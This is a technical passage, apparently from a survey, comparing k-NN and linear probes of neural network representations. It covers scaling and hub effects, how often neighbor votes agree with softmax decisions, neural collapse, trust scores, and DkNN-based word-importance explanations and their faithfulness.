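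The k-NN lead depends heavily on the training settings. The 4.2-point lead is between the best recipes for each method, chosen by their average over ten tasks, most of which depend on good nearest neighbors. Averaged over all nine combinations of image alteration and masking, the lead was only 0.5 points. After Fuller and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, training all their weights on labeled images, the best MAE reached 83.0% and the best Half-Swingers 83.1%, so neither probe's ranking predicted a meaningful difference.

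The two probes sometimes agree. *Less Is More* (2026) tested whether carefully chosen subsets of a satellite image archive make better training data than the whole archive, and both probes favored the subsets. The k-NN probe still involved some fitting, since the paper used validation data to choose the number of neighbors, the summary vector, and the distance measure (Euclidean or cosine) for each dataset.

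### Uneven dimensions

A k-NN probe depends on the scale of each dimension. Suppose one of 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 100 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the large dimension contributes 20,000 to the squared distance between two examples, and the other 767 together contribute 1,534. The large dimension therefore supplies 93% of the total, whether or not it is related to the class. A linear probe can compensate by giving that dimension a small weight, although it may not do so fully if it is trained with a penalty on large weights or stopped early.

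Some transformers come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four older language models with 768 dimensions per layer. They split the cosine similarity of two words' vectors into one term per dimension, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$.

In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. This is not a problem if the dimension has nearly the same value for every word, since it then raises all similarities together. But in XLNet's last layer, the dimensions left after removing the dominant one explained 2.8% of the variation in the original similarities. A word's nearest neighbors with and without that one dimension would be almost completely different.

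Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had much less influence on these predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions about Euclidean distance.

The size of the problem varies widely among newer models, so it has to be measured for each model and layer. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations peaked at 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B but reached around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance.

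When two vectors share a value much larger than their other values, their cosine similarity is close to 1, but the shared value doesn't affect their Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to 0.99 if both gain a third coordinate of 10. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes this effect in image models, where a few tokens have very large values in the same dimensions. These tokens have high cosine similarity even when they come from unrelated images.

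### Standardizing and whitening

The simplest correction is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In tests by Timkey and van Schijndel, it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity. It also removed an apparent loss of quality in the later layers that came from the distance measure, not the representations.

Whitening goes further and also removes correlations between dimensions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

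$$\tilde{h} = D^{-1/2}\,U^{T}(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean representation, the columns of $U$ are the directions along which the data vary independently, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the variance along each one. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1. If two dimensions are near copies of each other, standardization still counts their shared information twice, while whitening does not.

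Neither correction uses the labels, so neither can single out the dimensions that matter for the class. In the case with 100 noise coordinates, the useful coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so standardization doubles the gap between cats and dogs. The nearest neighbor is then right about two thirds of the time, which is an improvement but still far below the linear probe's perfect score. Whitening can also do harm, because it magnifies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 a hundredfold, even if that direction contains only noise. It can't be applied directly when there are more dimensions than examples, because some directions then have no measured variance.

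Another approach trains the network to spread its representations evenly. In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) describe a theorem for an earlier method, LeJEPA. If the later task is unknown, a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction gives the lowest worst-case error for both linear regression and k-NN. Several groups have since proposed other distributions, such as an even spread over a sphere. Tandon and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict the theorem, because they involve spaces that break LeJEPA's assumptions. Their own method spreads examples evenly within local clusters, and it beat LeJEPA on both probes. The lowest worst-case error over all possible tasks evidently doesn't guarantee the best result on the tasks people test.

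### Hubs

Even when all dimensions have the same scale, k-NN still has a problem with hubs, which are stored examples that appear in a great many neighbor lists. One image did so in Doimo's study of ResNet152.

Hubs appear in high-dimensional data even without any unusual images. Suppose representations have 100 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from a stored example $h$ to a random input then averages

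$$100 + \|h\|^2$$

so examples near the center are closer to everything. The squared length $\|h\|^2$ averages 100, but about one example in a hundred has a value of 70 or less. With 1,000 stored examples and ten neighbors per input, an average example appears in 1% of the neighbor lists. One with a squared length of 70 appears in about 8%, and one with 136 in almost none. The hub votes for its own label in all those lists, and the distant example hardly ever gets to vote.

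Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this cause if the data are centered on the origin. Otherwise, examples that point in the average direction become hubs instead. A linear probe has no comparable problem at prediction time, because it doesn't look up individual examples.

### Learning the task or missing the information

The main objection to trained probes is that they may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network has done. Testing on held-out data exposes memorized labels, but a probe can still generalize well using features that the network ignores. In the extreme case, a probe with as many layers as the network could classify images from the raw pixels, and its accuracy would not be evidence of anything the network had done.

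A linear probe limits the danger, because a unit in a fully connected next layer could do the same computation. Its success therefore shows that the network could use the information, but not that it does. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) relies on this difference to study networks made by averaging copies trained on different data. If a new linear probe on the last hidden layer succeeds where the network's own final layer fails, the hidden layer contains the class information and the final layer isn't using it.

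The k-NN probe can't reweight dimensions, so it is harder to argue that the probe itself learned the task. But it isn't a simple classifier, because it uses every training label and can draw boundaries far more complicated than a straight line, as the exclusive-or case shows.

The opposite complaint is that an untrained vote misses information. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) shows a photograph of a cat and a laptop whose nearest neighbors are all laptops. Cropping the image to the cat indicates that the network can represent cats, and the paper suggests that the two objects compete for influence on the distance. But the crop is a different input, so it doesn't prove that the vector for the full photograph contains information about the cat. A linear probe for "cat" on the uncropped photographs would test that directly.

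Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed*, provide stronger evidence for this complaint. In their system, a small network encodes each image in its weights, and a transformer called the reader classifies the image from those weights. They added a training penalty to pull the weights for images of the same class together. The class consistency of the five nearest neighbors rose from 23.75% to 25.70%, but the reader's accuracy fell from 61.65% to 59.24%. The rise in consistency did not hold up in a matched comparison across several training runs, where consistency fell by 0.35 points and the reader's accuracy fell by 3.29 points.

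They then looked for the information the reader was using and found much of it in the biases, the constants that each unit of the small network adds to its input. Neutralizing the biases lowered the reader's accuracy by 13.5 to 20.3 points, while doing the same to weights of equal variance changed it by less than one point. Leaving the biases out of the distance calculation lowered neighbor consistency only from 23.75% to 22.32%. As in the case with 100 noise coordinates, the distance depended little on the numbers that mattered most to the reader's accuracy.

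The weights of a small network are an unusual input, so this effect may differ in size in ordinary hidden layers. But it does mean that a weak neighbor vote at a layer is poor evidence that the layer lacks information about the class. A strong vote on held-out inputs is more informative, because the classes are unlikely to form consistent neighborhoods under a fixed distance unless the representation contains information about them. A k-NN probe is also the more relevant test for DkNN and DWAC, because they decide by distance and information that only a linear probe can find does not help their predictions.

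## When hidden-layer votes and the softmax decision agree, and what disagreement means

A k-NN probe can be as accurate as the network it tests and still give different answers, so the close accuracies of DkNN and the softmax head don't show that the two make the same decisions. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate never disagree if they make the same mistakes on the same inputs, but they disagree on 20% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same input.

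The agreement rate $A$ measures this directly. It is the share of inputs that the vote $v$ and the network $f$ give the same label. A second rate counts only the inputs that the network gets wrong, where $y$ is the true label:

$$A = P\bigl(v(x) = f(x)\bigr), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P\bigl(v(x) = f(x) \mid f(x) \neq y\bigr)$$

Papernot and McDaniel offer neighbors as explanations that help people understand a model's failures, and for that purpose the second rate matters more. If the network classifies a cat as a dog and the neighbors are mostly cats, the neighbors don't explain the mistake. The overall rate can hide this problem because most inputs are easy for both classifiers. (In a DWAC the question doesn't arise, because the weighted vote is the only decision.)

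Suppose a two-class network gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right. The table shows three different votes that each agree with it on 980 inputs.

| Agreements on the 950 correct decisions | Agreements on the 50 errors | Agreement on errors | Accuracy of the vote | Network errors among the 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 50 | 100% | 93% | 0 |
| 940 | 40 | 80% | 95% | 10 |
| 950 | 30 | 60% | 97% | 20 |

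The vote in the top row reproduces every network error, so it could help explain the errors but cannot warn of them. The vote in the bottom row is the best warning and the most accurate classifier, but it disagrees with the network on 40% of the errors it would have to explain. In the middle row, the network has a 50% chance of being wrong when the vote disagrees with it. Agreement is much less informative, because it only lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 4.1%.

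If $a$ is the network's accuracy, the overall rate sets a minimum for agreement on errors:

$$A_{\text{err}} \ge 1 - \frac{1 - A}{1 - a}$$

In the example, the minimum is 60%. It is above zero only if the agreement rate is higher than the network's accuracy.

### Agreement by layer

*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) compared a network's label for each of 1,000 test images with the label of the nearest training image. Agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer to 99.8% at the last on MNIST, and from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

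Digits are easy to tell apart by their pixels, and any two classifiers with accuracies of 99% and 97% agree on at least 96% of inputs. High agreement at the first MNIST layer therefore doesn't show that the network has decided by then. On CIFAR-10, the nearest training image's label differed from the network's prediction for about one image in eight, even at the last layer.

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, found closer agreement between the neighbor vote and the softmax decision, using 30 neighbors and the representation just before the softmax head. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Agreement increased during training and approached 100% for the deepest network. High agreement is more informative on a hard dataset. If a network misclassifies 20% of images and the vote agrees with it on 98% of all images, the vote must reproduce at least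 90% of the network's errors. The paper reports only the overall agreement rate.

Their conclusion that a network's predictions are based on a nearest-neighbor search in the space it has learned is stronger than their results support. Two linear classifiers fitted to the same representations, a support vector machine and logistic regression, also agreed with the network at very high rates. Agreement therefore can't show which procedure a network uses, and a softmax head is known to apply fixed weights without any search.

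### True and random labels

Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, which a network can memorize but can't generalize from. They measured how far the vote's class shares $p_i$ were from the softmax probabilities $q_i$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When the network was trained on true labels, the divergence followed the same trend on training and test images. With random labels, the two curves matched only until the network had memorized the training set. The divergence then approached zero on training images and rose to a constant level on test images. The neighbors of a test image probably had mixed random labels, while the softmax head still gave a high probability to one class.

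Training on fewer images without the usual safeguards, to encourage overfitting, produced a milder version with true labels. The curves separated after memorization on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and slightly before it on CIFAR-100. High agreement on the training set is therefore poor evidence of agreement on new inputs.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a process that would make the vote and the softmax head agree. They kept training networks after these had classified practically all training images correctly. Across three architectures and seven image datasets, they observed four changes in the final representation, which they call neural collapse:

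1. The representations of each class's training images converge to their mean, $\mu_c$.
2. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean, $\mu_G$, and spread out at equal angles that are as wide as possible. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
3. The softmax head's weight vector for each class becomes proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
4. The network's decision becomes the class with the nearest mean.

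The fourth change follows from the others. If the weights are $\alpha(\mu_c - \mu_G)$ and the head's constants match them, the gap between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ for a representation $h$ is

$$s_a - s_b = \frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigl(\|h - \mu_b\|^2 - \|h - \mu_a\|^2\Bigr)$$

The class with the nearest mean therefore has the highest score. If all training examples of that class lie at its mean, they are also the nearest neighbors. As long as the class has at least $k$ examples, the vote and the softmax head then agree on every input, including those the network misclassifies.

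New images don't have to collapse for this to hold. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that new images did not collapse in any setting they tested. They argue that full collapse on new data is unachievable, because even a network trained on ten images would have to place every new image at the correct class mean.

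Collapse is often incomplete on training data too, so disagreement is possible. Suppose all cats lie at 0 on a line and many dogs are spread evenly between 6 and 14, with a mean of 10. A new image at 4 is closer to the cats' mean, so a nearest-mean rule gives "cat". But its nearest neighbors are dogs, because the closest dogs are 2 units away and the cats are 4. Such inputs lie between the classes, where the network is also most likely to be wrong. Papyan and colleagues found that disagreement between the network and the nearest-mean rule on test images tended toward zero, but they did not test a nearest-neighbor vote.

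Earlier layers give less reason to expect agreement. In a preliminary test of a small network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first collapsed least. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. DkNN adds up votes from all layers, so collapse in the last layer does not guarantee that the combined vote matches the softmax decision.

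Hui and colleagues point out that a network trained for less than one pass through its data doesn't collapse, because it never fits its training set. Networks are commonly trained this way on very large collections of web text.

Complete collapse would guarantee agreement only at the cost of an arbitrary neighbor list, as with class collapse under the contrastive losses.

### Matching accuracy with ten examples

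*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses the neighbors' vote as the prediction. Its method, EBE-DNN, runs k-NN on one layer of a trained ResNet18 and gives each neighbor a weight of $1/k$, so with ten neighbors, the labels of those ten examples fully determine the prediction. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the vote was at least as accurate as ResNet18 at the best layers, and the number of neighbors made little difference.

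On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15. This is probably because layer 15 appears to be the last convolution in a ResNet18 block, and the network adds its output to a copy of the block's input. The output is only a correction to that input, so on its own it lacks much of what the next layer receives.

The retrieved examples also depend on the layer. For a photograph of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images that were similar in color but not very similar in shape. Middle layers retrieved cars with similar fronts, and some of the examples from the last layers looked quite different from the photograph. Several of these lists may support "automobile", so we can't tell from the vote's accuracy which list reflects the basis of the network's decision.

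Dong and colleagues describe the examples as aligned with the network's decision-making, but they measured accuracy, not how often the vote and the network agree. Where the vote is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on at least as large a share of inputs as the gap in accuracy, so the vote can't be a perfect account of the network.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turn disagreement into a graded warning. Their method first removes the most isolated training examples from each class, since these may be outliers. It then computes

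$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example of the predicted class}}$$

If a network predicts "dog" and the nearest dog is 2 units away but the nearest cat is 1 unit away, the score is 0.5. A score below 1 means the nearest remaining example has a different label from the prediction.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low score means it disagrees. The proof assumes that an input clearly closer to one class is more likely to belong to it, which may not hold in a given representation. Even the best possible classifier makes errors on ambiguous inputs, so the guarantee covers unreasonable decisions, not every mistake.

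On five small datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. With image networks, the score gave little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Neural collapse may partly explain this. In a collapsed network, the softmax scores already depend on the distances to the class means, so the trust score adds little new information.

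NeighborAgg, the method in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines the classifier's confidence with a neighbor score. In a test on credit card defaults, it generally lowered the confidence of misclassified cases, and lowered it more in dense regions of the data.

### Using the vote when the network is unsure

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, go further and let the vote replace uncertain predictions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They keep the network's prediction if its softmax confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise use a distance-weighted vote in the last layer. The table shows accuracy without and with the vote.

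| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, small original set | 75.7% / 75.8% | 82.8% / 82.8% |
| SNLI, with edited sentences added | 70.5% / 71.0% | 76.8% / 77.3% |
| ANLI, written to mislead earlier models | 47.2% / 48.5% | 44.4% / 47.9% |
| HANS, designed to expose shortcuts | 52.4% / 52.4% | 59.3% / 59.6% |

The largest gain, 3.5 percentage points, is about 112 of 3,200 test questions. The half-point gains on the edited SNLI data are about ten questions out of 2,000. On HANS, the vote raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6% on one difficult group of questions where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT's overall accuracy didn't change, so the vote must have introduced about as many errors elsewhere as it corrected in this group.

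A wrong label in the training data can also cause disagreement. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of 1,666 training examples. They flagged a training example if it was the nearest neighbor of a validation example and its label differed from BERT's prediction for that validation example. This found 73% of the mislabeled examples, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. Ranking the training examples by their loss required checking about 65% of the dataset to find as many. Random errors are probably easier to find than the mistakes people make on ambiguous sentences.

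### Changing the confidence but not the label

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, uses neighbors to adjust a language-model classifier's confidence while leaving its label alone. A small network turns the language model's frozen representations into shorter vectors and class scores $z_i$. The method goes through the training examples from the nearest outward and counts how many in a row have the predicted label and were themselves classified correctly. With $q$ as this count, the output for class $i$ is

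$$\frac{(2 + q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_c (2 + q)^{d z_c}}$$

The factor $d$ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the nearest example gets farther away. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0. If $d$ is 1, the top probability is 0.80 with no matching neighbors and 0.99 with eight. If $d$ is 0.5, the top probability with eight is 0.91. If $d$ is 0, both classes have probability 0.5, however many neighbors match.

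The count $q$ is 0 if the nearest example has a different label, even if the next 99 all match, so one mislabeled training example can make a good prediction look unreliable. The method is meant for deciding which predictions to accept, where rejecting a correct one may do less harm than accepting a wrong one.

Schmaltz trained the classifier on film reviews and tested it on other reviews and on social media posts, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among accepted predictions in each class. According to the paper, the method was more robust on unfamiliar inputs than existing ways of calibrating softmax outputs.

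### Explanation or second opinion

Even perfect agreement would not show that a prediction depends on the retrieved examples. According to Sun and colleagues, neighbor methods assume that these examples contributed most to the prediction. If so, removing them and retraining the network should often change the prediction.

For each of 500 test images per dataset, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed up to 20 neighbors from the training set and retrained the network. On MNIST, at most 1% of the predictions changed. On CIFAR-10, 19% to 23% changed, but removing more neighbors did not change more predictions. The loss on CIFAR-10 fell for about 70% of the images, although removing useful examples should raise it. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report a comparison with networks retrained on the full dataset, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain many of the changes.

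Rajani and colleagues instead removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often in neighbor lists. BERT's performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number at random. As a group, these examples mattered to training, but the test doesn't show that any single prediction depended on its own neighbors.

A vote fully explains the label when the vote itself decides it, as in EBE-DNN. In a network with a softmax head, the vote can at best serve as a proxy for the decision, and only at a layer where it also reproduces most of the network's errors on new data. At other layers, the vote is the output of a different classifier, which isn't independent of the softmax head because both use the same learned representation.

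One of BERT's errors shows how a shared representation can lead the neighbor vote and the softmax to the same mistake. The first sentence described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second said that his feet were off the ground. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training examples that Rajani and colleagues show were all labeled as contradictions, so they would have supported the wrong prediction. All four also mentioned colors, and a separate test of word importance indicated that BERT associated color words with contradiction.

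## Measuring word importance by the loss of neighbor support

A list of neighbors doesn't show which words make an input similar to them. For BERT's error about the jumping man, a reader had to notice that all four neighbors mentioned colors. Wallace and colleagues measured each word's role directly by removing the words of a sentence one at a time and counting how many neighbors stopped supporting the prediction.

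### Leaving out one word at a time

Their method adapts an older technique called leave-one-out. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the softmax confidence in the predicted class $y$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the sentence without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

If removing "charming" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70, the importance of "charming" is 0.25. A word has negative importance if the confidence rises without it. A sentence of 20 words needs 21 passes through the network. Using the gradient takes less computation because it estimates the effect of every word at once, treating each effect as linear.

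Softmax confidence is a poor basis for such scores if it stays high when essential words are missing. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this by removing unimportant words for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In SNLI, a task where the network judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise), they could shorten the hypotheses to an average of 1.5 words. In one case only "dancing" remained, and the network still predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.71, down from 0.98. In a reading comprehension task, they reduced a question to the single word "did", and the confidence in the answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the originals.

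The importance scores were also unstable. In another question, removing just the lowest-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

### Counting lost neighbors

Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced softmax confidence with DkNN's conformity score. If $V_y(x)$ is the number of neighbors with label $y$ over all $l$ layers, the importance of a word becomes

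$$g(w_i) = \frac{V_y(x) - V_y(x_{-i})}{lk}$$

DkNN needs vectors of the same length for every sentence, but a text network produces one vector per word position. For a recurrent network (a BiLSTM), which reads the sentence word by word in both directions, Wallace and colleagues used each layer's final state. For a convolutional network, which scans groups of three to five words, they used max pooling, which keeps each feature's largest value across all positions. For SNLI, the network turns the two sentences into vectors $u$ and $v$ and combines them as $[u;\ v;\ u * v;\ |u - v|]$, where $*$ multiplies matching entries. DkNN searches for neighbors only in the two layers after this step.

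With $k = 75$, the number of layers determines how finely the score can vary:

| Network | Layers | Votes | Smallest change in conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 5 | 375 | 0.27 percentage points |
| Convolutional | 4 | 300 | 0.33 |
| SNLI classifier | 2 | 150 | 0.67 |

Suppose 360 of 375 neighbors support "positive" for a full sentence, and 330 support it when "charming" is removed. Conformity falls from 96% to 88%, so the importance of "charming" is 0.08. Because a few neighbors can change a word's rank, Wallace and colleagues used an exact neighbor search. A 20-word sentence requires 105 searches in the five-layer network.

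As on the other five text tasks, replacing the softmax head with DkNN barely changed the accuracy on SNLI (81.0%, down from 81.2%).

### Fewer highlighted words

Wallace and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which the network classified as positive or negative. They divided each word's importance by the total for the sentence and counted a word as highlighted if the absolute value of its share was at least 0.05. The sentences averaged 20.23 words.

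| Method | Highlighted words per sentence | Average rank of "terribly" |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity leave-one-out | 3.65 | 7.9 |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 5.79 | 1.68 |
| Gradient | 5.32 | 1.1 |

In "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful", both confidence-based methods gave "unfaithful" substantial importance, although it is the film's title. Conformity leave-one-out gave it none.

A shorter list is not necessarily more accurate. Part of the difference may come from dividing by the total. Suppose a review has four positive words, each of which adds 2 to the gap between the two class scores. The softmax confidence is 0.9997 for the full review and 0.9975 without any one of the words. Each drop is only 0.2 percentage points, but after the division every word has a share of 0.25 and looks very important. If no neighbor changes its label, conformity leave-one-out gives all four words zero.

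The last column of the table comes from a test of words whose meaning depends on context. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great" and replaced it with "terribly awesome", "terribly wonderful" or "terribly impressive". This gave 66 sentences, probably three versions of 22 originals. They then ranked the words from most negative to most positive. Both confidence-based methods usually put "terribly" at or near the most negative end, although it strengthens the praise. Conformity leave-one-out did this far less often, but words with zero importance are tied, so its average rank of 7.9 also depends on how the sort breaks ties.

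### Giveaway words in SNLI

SNLI contains annotation artifacts, words that reveal the label because of how people wrote the examples. For instance, many people wrote a hypothesis that follows from the premise by replacing a detail such as "playing in a park" with "outside". For contradictions, they often used negations or words such as "sleeping". Classifiers that see only the hypothesis therefore do considerably better than always guessing the most common label.

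Wallace and colleagues took the five strongest artifacts for each label from earlier work and measured how highly each method ranked them, where rank 1 is the most important word in the input. The table shows some of these 15 words.

| Label | Word | Conformity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Follows | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Neither | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
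| Neither | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Contradicts | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| Contradicts | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Conformity leave-one-out ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than the confidence version did, and the two tied on "nobody". The average rank over all 15 words was 2.1 with conformity and 3.7 with confidence.

Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that conformity is better at revealing biases a network has learned. But the ranking can't prove that the network relied on these words, because an artifact is a property of the dataset. A method based on training neighbors may favor such words simply because sentences that share them tend to have the same label. The SNLI test also counts it as a success when a method gives a word high importance because of its usual label, but the SST test counts scoring by such an association as a mistake for "terribly," which presumably appears more often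 in negative reviews.

One SNLI example provides better evidence. The premise describes a man in a blue shirt, and the network predicts that both "a man is wearing a blue shirt" and "a man is wearing a black shirt" follow from it. For the black-shirt sentence, conformity leave-one-out gives "wearing" high importance. Changing the color did not change the label, so the network failed to use the color correctly, regardless of how much importance either method gives the color word.

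### Redundant sentences and calibration

Conformity leave-one-out sometimes finds no important words. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a review that expresses the same opinion in four ways. If one is removed, the other three are enough to keep the neighbors the same. Confidence leave-one-out still registers small changes in such a review. Wallace and colleagues therefore describe their conformity method as having much higher precision but slightly lower recall, judged by how people perceive the words' sentiment.

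They also tried calibrating both scores. Temperature scaling did not improve confidence leave-one-out. With two classes, it cannot change the order of the words, because confidence always rises with the gap between the class scores, and dividing that gap by a constant preserves the order. Conformal calibration did not help the conformity version either. A label's p-value (the basis of credibility) never falls when the label gains votes, so calibration can create ties between words but can't reverse their order.

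The method also requires a single prediction from a fixed-size representation, so it does not apply directly to translation or to selecting an answer from a passage. On SST and SNLI, Wallace and colleagues could not find examples that made sense to people among the training examples that supplied the votes.

### Agreement with people and faithfulness

The claim that conformity gives better explanations rests largely on their agreement with human intuition. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgment measures only plausibility, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model.

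They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

The "terribly" test has this problem. If removing "terribly" makes the softmax head more confident that a review is positive, the word is negative evidence for that head, even if a person would read it differently. Confidence leave-one-out then correctly exposes a flaw in the network, which a more sensible-looking explanation would hide. The conformity version measures the effect on the neighbor vote, so it is less informative about a softmax head.

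An erasure test is one way to check faithfulness without human judgment: it removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The choice of output also matters, because a test that measures changes in softmax confidence favors explanations based on that confidence. Wallace and colleagues did not run such a test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

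### Shortened sentences as unusual inputs

Leave-one-out also assumes that the network treats a shortened sentence like any other. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that it often doesn't. A network has not learned from data how to handle inputs with missing words, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights and other training choices, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

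They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from SNLI and SST-2 inputs, using ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa. The removal method clearly affected the results. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting words outright lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them. Leave-one-out also deletes words outright, but only one at a time, which is about 5% of an average SST sentence and 14% of a seven-word hypothesis such as "the pets are sleeping on the grass".

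Hase and colleagues then trained BERT on ordinary inputs together with copies that had most of their words removed. This raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. In erasure tests on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, removing the most important words found by a random search lowered ordinary BERT's confidence by 55.8 points, but the retrained version's by only 31.6. Some of this difference may arise because the retrained model has learned to predict from less evidence.

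The retrained model learns to give a fragment the same label as the full sentence. Feng and colleagues instead trained their networks to be uncertain about fragments. In reading comprehension, this increased the length of the shortest questions that still produced the same answer from 2.3 to 5.0 words, without reducing accuracy. The two approaches teach opposite responses to missing words, so they may also produce different importance scores.

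Conformity does not avoid the problem, since a shortened sentence can lose neighbors either because the missing word mattered or because the sentence has become odd. Few words were highlighted in the SST experiment, which suggests that oddness alone rarely changed many votes. Wallace and colleagues did not repeat Feng and colleagues' word-removal experiment with conformity, which would have shown whether neighbor support falls when only a meaningless fragment remains.

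### Neighbors and word importance in transformers

Wallace and colleagues tested only recurrent and convolutional networks. Rajani and colleagues later worked with transformers. They used neighbors to suggest which words might matter, then checked those words with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered versions of an input. Because LIME relies on the softmax probabilities, this check did not test conformity leave-one-out.

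They found readable neighbors on SNLI, which Wallace and colleagues had not. In one case, they trained BERT on a small set of original SNLI examples, then again after adding versions that people had edited to change the label. The added examples removed the false link between colors and contradictions but introduced one between "not" and contradictions. BERT now labeled a hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction, although it had classified the same example correctly before. All four nearest training examples shown also contained "not", and three were labeled "contradiction". LIME gave "not" the highest weight. With the added examples, BERT's accuracy was also 10% lower on hypotheses that contained a negation and followed from the premise, which suggests the problem extends beyond this one case.

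### Attributing a k-NN decision to its features

Other researchers compute importance from the distances behind a k-NN vote instead of removing features. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite a two-class k-NN classifier as an equivalent three-layer network. The first layer compares every example $u_i$ of one class with every example $u_j$ of the other:

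$$z_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j) \cdot \left(x - \frac{u_i + u_j}{2}\right) = \|x - u_j\|^2 - \|x - u_i\|^2$$

The next two layers pick out the second-nearest example from each class. With $k = 3$, a class needs two votes to win, so the class whose second-nearest example is closer to the input wins. The output is the difference between the squared distances from the input to these two examples. This difference changes smoothly even when the vote does not.

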